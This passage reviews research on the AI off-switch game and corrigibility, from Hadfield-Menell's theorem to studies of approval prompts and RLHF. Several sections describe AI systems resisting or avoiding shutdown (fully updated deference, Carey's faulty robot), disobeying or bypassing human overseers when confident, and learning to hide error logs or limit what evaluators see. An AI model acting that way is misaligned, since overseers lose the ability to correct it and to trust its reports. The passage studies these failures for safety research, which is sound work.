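The central theorem is that deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. For a robot that would otherwise have acted, the advantage equals the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm. For the storage agent in case V, that is 0.2 × 30 = 6, the value already found for asking the principal.

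The argument works only if the human's choice is connected to U. If lightning switched the robot off at random and left it running with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The robot would have a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from the human. A robot already certain of U gains nothing by waiting. It is indifferent to waiting if the human is sure to choose correctly, and it has a reason to bypass the human if there is any chance of a mistake.

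Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility should never prefer to ignore free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If e stands for a possible piece of evidence and u(a) for the utility of action a, the theorem is

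Σ P(e) × max E[u(a) | e] ≥ max E[u(a)]

where each maximum is over the available actions. The left side is the expected utility of learning e and then choosing, and the right side is that of choosing now. The inequality holds because an agent can always learn the evidence and then do what it would have done anyway. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive.

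Making a robot more uncertain about what people want strengthens its incentive to defer to them, but can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that received noisy evidence of what a customer wanted, and varied how uncertain each robot remained afterwards. The robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Robots with more uncertainty than that were worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss in value grew with the number of actions available.

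### Booking a hotel

In an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), a software assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob proposes the booking instead, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the average utility in those cases is 30. If she declines, the utility is 0. Asking first therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, so Rob should ask.

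In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth adds a version in which Rob is more confident, with the utility equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5.

| Range of possible utilities | Book at once | Defer to Alice | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

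Both ranges are 100 wide, but the gain from deferring is sixteen times smaller in the second case because the worst possible loss is a quarter as large. For a range of this width where booking has a positive average value, the probability that Alice would dislike the hotel is L/100, where L is the worst possible loss, and the average loss if she does is L/2. The gain is the product of these, L²/200. If Rob learned that Alice would certainly like the hotel, he would have no reason left to defer.

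The theorem guarantees that deferring is never worse, but deferring may improve the outcome only slightly. A small loss or a small chance of error can outweigh a gain of 0.5.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that people sometimes choose badly. Their example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, they assume that the human allows the action with probability

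π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A human with β close to zero is almost always right, and a human with a very large β is close to tossing a coin. Mistakes are most likely when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is unsure and the human's choices track U closely. The second is the robot's expected loss if its overseer overruled it at random. A robot with μ = 0, which favors neither option, always gains by deferring to a human whose choices track U closely, but a confident robot with an unreliable overseer may not.

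Neth shows how little unreliability this can take. Let ε be the probability that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really wants, perhaps because the line is noisy or because she is deceiving herself. In the second hotel case, there is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, and she then approves with probability 1 − ε. There is a 10% chance that she doesn't want it, and she then approves by mistake with probability ε. Deferring is worth

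0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is still worth 40. Deferring is better only when 41ε is less than 0.5, so Rob has no reason to defer if the error rate is above about 1.2%.

The first hotel case allows a far higher error rate. Deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking at once is worth 10, so deferring is better as long as Alice is wrong less than about 31% of the time. In general, let G be the expected gain from good bookings and B the expected loss from bad ones, each already weighted by its probability. Deferring is better when Alice's error rate is below B / (G + B). This threshold falls towards zero as Rob becomes more confident that the booking is good, so for any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if he is confident enough.

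None of this contradicts Good's theorem, because an agent that defers does more than learn Alice's answer. It also gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book whether or not Alice approved. Even after a refusal, the expected utility of booking is about +2.8.

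One reply is that a machine should sometimes overrule people who make mistakes. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a version of this claim in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their setup, a human gives a series of orders, and the robot infers the human's preferences from them and may disobey. A robot with a correct model that acts on its best estimate of those preferences never does worse, on average, than one that obeys every order. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, with ten possible actions and ten features that the human might care about, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only orders to take the best available action.

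Neth accepts that disobedience can be rational from Rob's point of view. But it looks reasonable from outside only if Rob's prior, the probabilities it started with, was reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers struggle to write down the right reward function, and the game seemed to make the machine defer even if they got it wrong. If the machine's deference depends on its prior over human preferences, designers have to get that prior right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier. A machine confident in its plan to stop climate change might carry it out without asking, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange.

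### When the agent does not value learning

Neth's other objection is that Good's theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to revise their probabilities by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence, because evidence can mislead. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers may also refuse it. Designers may have good reasons to build either kind. Many people are cautious in these ways and may want a machine that acts for them to be cautious too.

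Exact conditionalization is also impractical because it is NP-hard in general, so a machine has to approximate it. A machine that knows this should give some probability to updating wrongly. Neth has shown elsewhere that any such probability makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

Critics could answer that such situations may be rare, but Neth replies that nobody has shown this and that one failure could be irreversible. This is a good reason not to call the theorem a guarantee. It is much less clear how often the problem would arise in practice, since that depends on how an agent approximates the Bayesian rule. Misleading answers are a more immediate concern because people often give them.

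The AI off-switch problem also has a version in which the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the human's utilities from signals. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch. If the human's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but not sufficient. This supports Russell's advice against overconfident machines, but it also means that uncertain machines are not guaranteed to defer.

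### Repeated decisions and costly questions

The original game has one round, so a robot that switches off loses no later opportunities. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave examine what happens when switching off does mean losing later opportunities. "Corrigibility" means an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions to choose from. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that this action is harmful, but it still has 99 rounds to find out whether the other is useful, so it does better to stay on and propose that one next. Freedman and Gleave fix this problem by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. A human who could have said "wait" but says "shut off" must think that neither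 action is worth taking, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

Longer games are also difficult because the human has to judge long plans and will make more mistakes. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe and nearly useless. If there is any penalty for asking, the robot will sometimes act without asking. In the second hotel case, it does so when the penalty is above 0.5.

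Freedman and Gleave don't regard every failure to obey a shutdown order as dangerous, and they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In their examples, a robot that ignores the order usually waits or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. This behaviour is reassuring only if the robot has understood the rejection correctly, which requires a sound model of the human.

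### Errors in the agent's model

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when that model is wrong. They gave some simulated robots too few features to represent everything the human cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

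They also devised a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each, works out whether it would have obeyed had that been the only order it had ever received. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the preferences that make the orders most probable, should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the robots with missing features and did not make the others worse.

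Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes an error that more learning can't correct. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54. The faulty robot would then prefer the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ.

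In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy can give the human a positive expected result. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2, whatever θ is, while shutting down is worth 0.

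Carey compares this with a robot whose programmers have hard-coded it to stop on command. The human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. A sound robot produces a value of 1 and a faulty one produces 0, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the state in which the switch works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down may make it shut down when nobody wants it to. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch can lead it to do so.

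The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, so cases where they are wrong don't refute it. But people want an off switch mainly for when other safeguards have failed, and an incentive to accept shutdown that depends on correct beliefs may fail at the same time. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify than on the whole prior and reward function being right. Milli and colleagues' check helps only with the kinds of error it can detect.

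### Fully updated deference

Even a robot without programming errors has less reason to defer as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which presents the argument associated with Yudkowsky, extends this point to a machine that can foresee its own learning.

Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is the true one, and gives each a probability of 1/3. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI believes that humans pursue the true function reasonably well, though less efficiently than it could. It starts optimising U₁ and sees its programmers move towards the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ each have a probability of 1/2.

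Suppose there are two candidate value functions, and one of them is true. If the AI optimised the true one, it would score 100 on that function and 0 on the other. It could instead choose a compromise that scores 40 on both, or leave the decision to humans, who would score 60 on whichever is true.

| What the AI does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Carries on optimising U₁ | 0 |
| Picks U₂ or U₃ and optimises it | 50 |
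| Compromises between U₂ and U₃ | 40 |
| Lets the humans shut it down | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which is true, then optimises it | up to 100 |

If the AI had only the first four options, it would accept shutdown, as Russell and colleagues hope. But the last option is better for it, because it values the humans for what they know and can get that knowledge by studying them without letting them stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation of their own model, in which the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information. They wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

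The AI accepts shutdown only because it believes that human behaviour reflects the true function. That belief implies that it can learn the function by watching people, so a designer who tried to make it believe otherwise would undermine its reason to accept shutdown. If no observation could show which function is true, the AI would average the remaining functions and act as though it had one fixed goal, like the agent with the destroyed box.

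The next step in the argument concerns T, the utility function that the AI would reach after seeing all the evidence it could gather. An AI intelligent enough to predict that it will eventually want to optimise T has a reason to protect its future self now, while it is still uncertain. The off switch is unnecessary if T matches what people really value, but if it doesn't, the AI will resist being switched off, just as it would if its designers had given it T from the start.

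Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because it doesn't know the colour, it seems to have a reason to let humans decide. Instead, it asks them, learns that the answer is red, and then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

Russell replied there that this AI is certain of something absurd. It could reach that conclusion only from a prior that gave zero probability to everything except coloured paperclips, whereas an assistance-game agent should start with a broad prior and stay cautious while it learns. Continuing to observe might also do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so the agent would have a reason to ask before doing that too. And if the agent ended up with a slightly wrong utility function,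 so that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule that people now know how to write to leave the agent's average over possible values far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce an AI that deserved to run things unsupervised, but not one that would let people correct a mistake in the rule.

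### Whether the fault lies in the prior

Ivan Vendrov develops Russell's reply. In the example with three utility functions, the AI gives the true human utility function a probability of zero because it isn't among the three. Vendrov proposes separating that error from the question of deference by supposing that the true function is included. If the AI refuses to shut down because it expects to do more good by staying on, either it is right, and shutting it down would make people worse off, or it is mistaken. Such mistakes can come from software bugs or poor reasoning, which threaten almost any approach to safety. Vendrov concludes that the "updated deference" problem combines a wrong prior with the difficulty of building capable systems that keep their beliefs accurate. A prior broad enough to include the true function is easy to describe in the abstract, but reasoning with one may be intractable.

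Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answers that the problem of a wrong prior can't be set aside, because it is why many researchers want corrigibility. They doubt that anyone can write a procedure that would learn human values correctly even with unlimited data, partly because the same behaviour may fit many different sets of preferences. They hope to avoid solving that problem by building an AI that accepts correction. The argument about updated deference shows that uncertainty about values doesn't let them avoid it, because relying on that uncertainty works only if the learning procedure is already good enough.

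Christiano is more hopeful about the period before an AI has learned everything it can. He suggests, crediting Russell with the idea, that cognitive science might improve quickly enough to keep the learning procedure adequate for the AIs that exist at the time. He also thinks an AI is very unlikely to kill everyone out of genuine uncertainty about what people want, since people so obviously want to stay alive. Vendrov largely agreed, adding that a good enough method of learning values could allow more time for safety research.

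Both positions imply that an uncertain agent has reason to accept correction while it has much to learn from people, and that this reason can't protect people if the agent's prior excludes what they want. They differ over how much protection people need once the agent has little left to learn. Some researchers don't rely on uncertainty for that protection. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference its own utility function and ranks it strictly above the reward for the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. The paper's guarantees also hold when the agent can observe only part of the situation.

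### A trained assistance-game agent

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small environments with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to both players' reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

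A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn, however, that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

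The AssistanceZero method separates prediction from choice. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions from what has happened so far. The assistant therefore has a probability for each type of block at every position, which it revises as the person builds. A search procedure then simulates possible moves, scores them using the network's predictions, and picks one.

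Training also required a simulated human. Models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted real players badly and built much faster than they did. The best results came from combining planning with imitation of five real people, whom Laidlaw and colleagues recorded over 18 building sessions. They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, pairing each with the simulated human for 1,000 houses:

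| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice, then alone and with each of three helpers in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and an expert human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections, so when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest.

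This is good evidence that an agent can maintain and use uncertainty about a very large set of goals, and that it can treat a correction as information about what someone wants. It is much weaker evidence about off switches, because the game didn't have one. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior suited the task, whereas Yudkowsky and Carey are concerned with agents whose prior is wrong for the task. Placing a block also had a predictable effect, so the assistant was unsure only about the player's values and next moves.

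Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. Messages would count as actions. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would see the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. It would gain little by fooling the simulated user, because the reward would come from the judge.

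## The view that oversight depends on who holds the missing facts

The off-switch theorem treats the value of an action as a single number, U, and assumes that the human can tell whether it is positive. That requires her to know both what the action will do and how much she would like the result. Often no single party knows both. The storage agent's principal knows which files matter, and the agent has read the script and knows which files the script deletes. Neither can tell alone whether U is positive, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent should wait for permission.

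### The partially observable off-switch game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cover this situation. Russell, who helped devise the original game, is a co-author. The moves are the same, and the human and the machine still share a payoff, but the payoff from acting now depends on a state of the world that neither may fully know. Each makes a private observation, which may reveal part of that state.

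Both sides know the rules and the probabilities, and asking does not reduce the payoff. The problem is to find the pair of strategies, one for each side, with the highest expected payoff.

In the File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained code that works properly on only one version, and only the machine knows whether it is legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

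| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system merely fails.

Suppose the machine always waits. A human on version 1.0 doesn't know which code she would be approving. Its average value to her is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

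Now suppose the machine runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, and the human answers as before. The four payoffs are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. The whole improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused because she couldn't rule out a crash. Garber and colleagues show that these strategies are the only optimal pair, so the machine should sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human.

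| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The machine decides alone | 1/2 |
| The machine always waits | 1 |
| The machine runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 7/4 |
| The machine reveals the code type and the human decides | 2 |

The option in the last row isn't available in the basic game, which has no messages. It shows that always waiting lowers the payoff here only because the machine can't communicate which code it has.

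In this example, the human privately knows a version number, which is an ordinary fact unrelated to her wishes. On this view of oversight, her approval is still useful because she knows something that the machine doesn't.

### More knowledge can mean less deference

In the two extreme cases, one side's observations are redundant, which Garber and colleagues define as adding nothing to what the other side's observations already reveal about the state. The machine can always wait without losing anything if its own observations are redundant, and it never needs to wait if the human's are. This holds even if neither side knows the full state. Deferring always works in the original off-switch game because the machine's observations there are redundant.

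A designer might conclude that informing the human better, or the machine worse, would make the machine defer more. Either change can do the opposite. In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the machine should always wait. She approves only on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, she refuses on 1.0, to avoid the −5, and approves on the other two versions. For code A, waiting for her answer would then give a total of −2 + 3 = 1 across the three versions, while running it at once gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The machine therefore asks only about code B, and the expected payoff rises to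 (2 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

Garber and colleagues also prove that in some games a machine defers less when it knows less, and that in others it defers less when it can send one more message. In both cases, new information lets the human and the machine distinguish combinations of states that they couldn't before, and exploiting the best combination may require the machine to defer more or less. Extra information never lowers the best payoff that the two can reach together, but it can lower the payoff they get if the human ignores what the machine's decision to ask reveals. If the machine can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring becomes optimal again.

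Less deference isn't obviously bad here, since the machine skips the question only when doing so raises a payoff that the human shares. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out things people care about, so a designer may want deference even at some loss of payoff. Nayebi builds on this version of the game in proposing to rank deference above the task. Under that ranking, the extra 3/4 from running legacy code unasked would not justify bypassing the human. Garber and colleagues use their examples to refute the general claim that an uncertain machine will always defer to a rational human, but they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

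### Requests as warnings

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies the division of information that matters most for autonomous agents, in which the machine has private information about effects and the human has private information about values. For example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. There is a 70% chance that the stack topples (−1,000), a 20% chance that the item falls (−700) and a 10% chance of a normal pick (0), so the attempt has an expected value of −840, compared with +430 if the bracket were sound.

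The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the attempt at 0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49 and would approve it. Asking her would reduce the payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to say yes, so it acts without asking. She would have stopped the action if she had known what the robot knew.

The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from the request that the attempt is worth −840, and she refuses. The robot may not be sure that she minds toppled stacks, but asking is worthwhile if it thinks the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12%. Her original estimate of 30% no longer matters. But if the robot asked before every retrieval, she would have no reason to abandon that estimate, and she would approve this retrieval too.

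Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. If it could also cancel the retrieval or show the operator the sensor reading, it would have simpler ways to avoid the accident. The example still fairly represents a bare approval prompt, from which the operator learns little except that the agent has asked.

### What a "yes" establishes

When a principal approves an action, she expects to like it, given what she believes it will do. If o is everything she has observed and u is the action's actual value, her approval shows that E[u | o] is at least zero, but u can still be far below zero. Approval therefore settles a question of values only if the agent has shown the likely effects truthfully and the principal has understood them. The warehouse operator would have sincerely said yes, but that would not have meant she accepted a toppled stack.

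Software agents often ask users to approve an action without showing its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, finds that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, they had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

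Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is an approved one and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

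| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last two prompts give both the principal's wishes and the evidence about effects, and people who saw them approved far fewer harmful requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points (95% interval: a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). The volunteers also judged invented tasks in which the effect statements were always correct. A real agent's monitoring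 software would sometimes miss an effect, and the principal would then approve a request based on a false account of what it would do.

### Training on approval

Developers use people's approval to train agents as well as to check them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between examples of an agent's behaviour, developers fit a reward function to those choices, and the agent learns to maximise it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when these people see only part of what the agent did.

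Let J be the true value of a policy and J_obs its average value as judged by evaluators from what they can see. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The difference between the two is

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate the agent's work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Suppose training selects a policy with a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J. The left side of the equation must then be larger for the selected policy, so its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ lower. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) puts the same point in terms of a trade: an inferior policy can look optimal only if the evaluators' error in its favour outweighs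 the value it loses.

Lang and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, an agent installs software and evaluators see only a log. The agent can discard error messages, so an empty log may mean that it never tried or that it failed and hid the failure. If evaluators think hiding is unlikely, they prefer an empty log to an error, and the agent learns in training to hide errors. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so evaluators who suspect that the agent skipped the job will teach it to print long logs that they don't want to read.

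A developer could try to correct for what the evaluators couldn't see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests working out what evaluators believed had happened and treating their feedback as a judgment of that. In an earlier experiment, evaluators watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand that seemed to hold a ball but was only in front of it. Under this proposal, their approval would count in favour of holding the ball.

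Even a perfect model of the evaluators' beliefs may not be enough. In the installation example, a success produces the same message whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. If evaluators who see that message think the two cases equally likely, their feedback determines only the average value of the two. An average of 5 could mean that both are worth 5, or that leaving errors visible is worth 0 and discarding them is worth 10. An agent that settled on the second pair of values would hide errors, and no further feedback of this kind would correct it. In three of four simulated tests, allowing for the evaluators' limited view led to the best policy, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three results to luck.

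*RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem arises whenever evaluators are seriously unsure about what they are seeing or what will follow from it, and proposes simulating the outcome before asking them to judge. On either account, an agent can learn the wrong values from people who know exactly what they want but don't know the consequences.

### When a helpful agent hides something

An agent trained on feedback may hide information to get a better rating. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever hide information. It never needs to if it has no private information and the human chooses optimally. In one example, an installation succeeds half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without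 a log, the human does best not to run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas RLHF can teach an assistant to keep it off.

An assistant with private information may have good reason to limit what a human sees. Suppose a human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her system. If the assistant can't send messages but can remove items from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones, because she will choose better even though she sees fewer options. An assistant may also distort what she sees to find out what she wants. It might make two similar computers look very different, so that her choice between them reveals a preference it can use later.

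Letting the two sides communicate freely removes both of these incentives, but not another that comes from human error. Suppose a human must pick one of two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual tells her which is better and by how much, and a short summary tells her only which is better. She picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in expected value that she perceives. With the summary, d is always 4, and her expected payoff is about 3.93. With the manual, d is 1 or 7. She often picks the worse option when d is 1, which lowers her expected payoff to about 3.86, so the assistant should give her the summary.

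Emmons and colleagues expect such incentives to persist in practice, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. So unless a principal knows the rule the agent follows, she can't tell from a short, clear approval prompt whether the agent left things out to help her or to get a "yes". Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

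### The dispute over approval prompts

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, criticise developers for treating the user as the safety mechanism. They argue that a user can intervene usefully only if she knows enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and has real control over it. Developers tend to provide a way to intervene, such as a confirmation button, and neglect the rest, partly because a button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The user then takes the blame for failures she had no practical way to prevent.

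Their main evidence is fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, averaging over each fly and then over the group. It used one fly's data for the whole group. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers found the error only by checking the agent's steps. But checking the steps is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

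People who have to review many requests can miss even visible dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, in each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was evaluating a feature it wanted to introduce, but these caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

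The best argument for keeping approval is that it can draw on facts only the principal knows. An automated check may detect that a command will delete a database, but it can't determine whether the owner still needs the data unless the owner has said so somewhere. People also seem to exercise more judgement when a question is about what they want, as it is when they review a plan. The same users who approve 97% of individual commands reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes.

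Imperfect approval can still be worth having. Suppose the storage agent's principal does as well as the volunteers who saw the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, stopping 75.8% of harmful deletions and wrongly refusing 14.2% of good ones. With a 20% chance of a bad loss, asking is worth

0.8 × 0.858 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.242 × 30 − 1 ≈ 4.4

compared with 2 for deleting at once. If the chance of a bad loss is below about 10%, the wrong refusals and the interruption cost more than the prompt saves. But if the loss were 3,000 instead of 30, asking would be worthwhile from a chance of about 0.1%.

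These figures probably overstate how many harmful requests a principal would catch, because half of the volunteers' requests were harmful, and people who rarely see a harmful request are likely to catch fewer. This is a reason for an agent to ask rarely, only about serious matters, and to show the effects of the proposed action when it asks. Both sides of the dispute accept something close to this. Passi and Singh say that human oversight will always be necessary. They want planned points where people can inspect and redirect an agent, with developers and employers sharing the responsibility. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when to use limited human attention, leaving aside how a machine might learn what people want.

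### How much to hand over

A principal who can't check every action has to decide how much to delegate, and she may be unsure of the agent's values, its competence or both. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) distinguish delegating every possible decision from delegating a particular kind of decision.

Delegating everything requires a great deal of trust. If the agent shares the principal's values, it is rational only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs. This means that, for any quantity X and any number t,

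E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

so that whenever she learns that the agent's estimate is at least t, hers is too. If their values may differ, she must also expect that, on learning the agent's beliefs and goals, she would rank the available actions as it does. Hardly any agent meets this standard. For a narrower range of decisions, an agent with somewhat different values can still be the better choice if it knows more.

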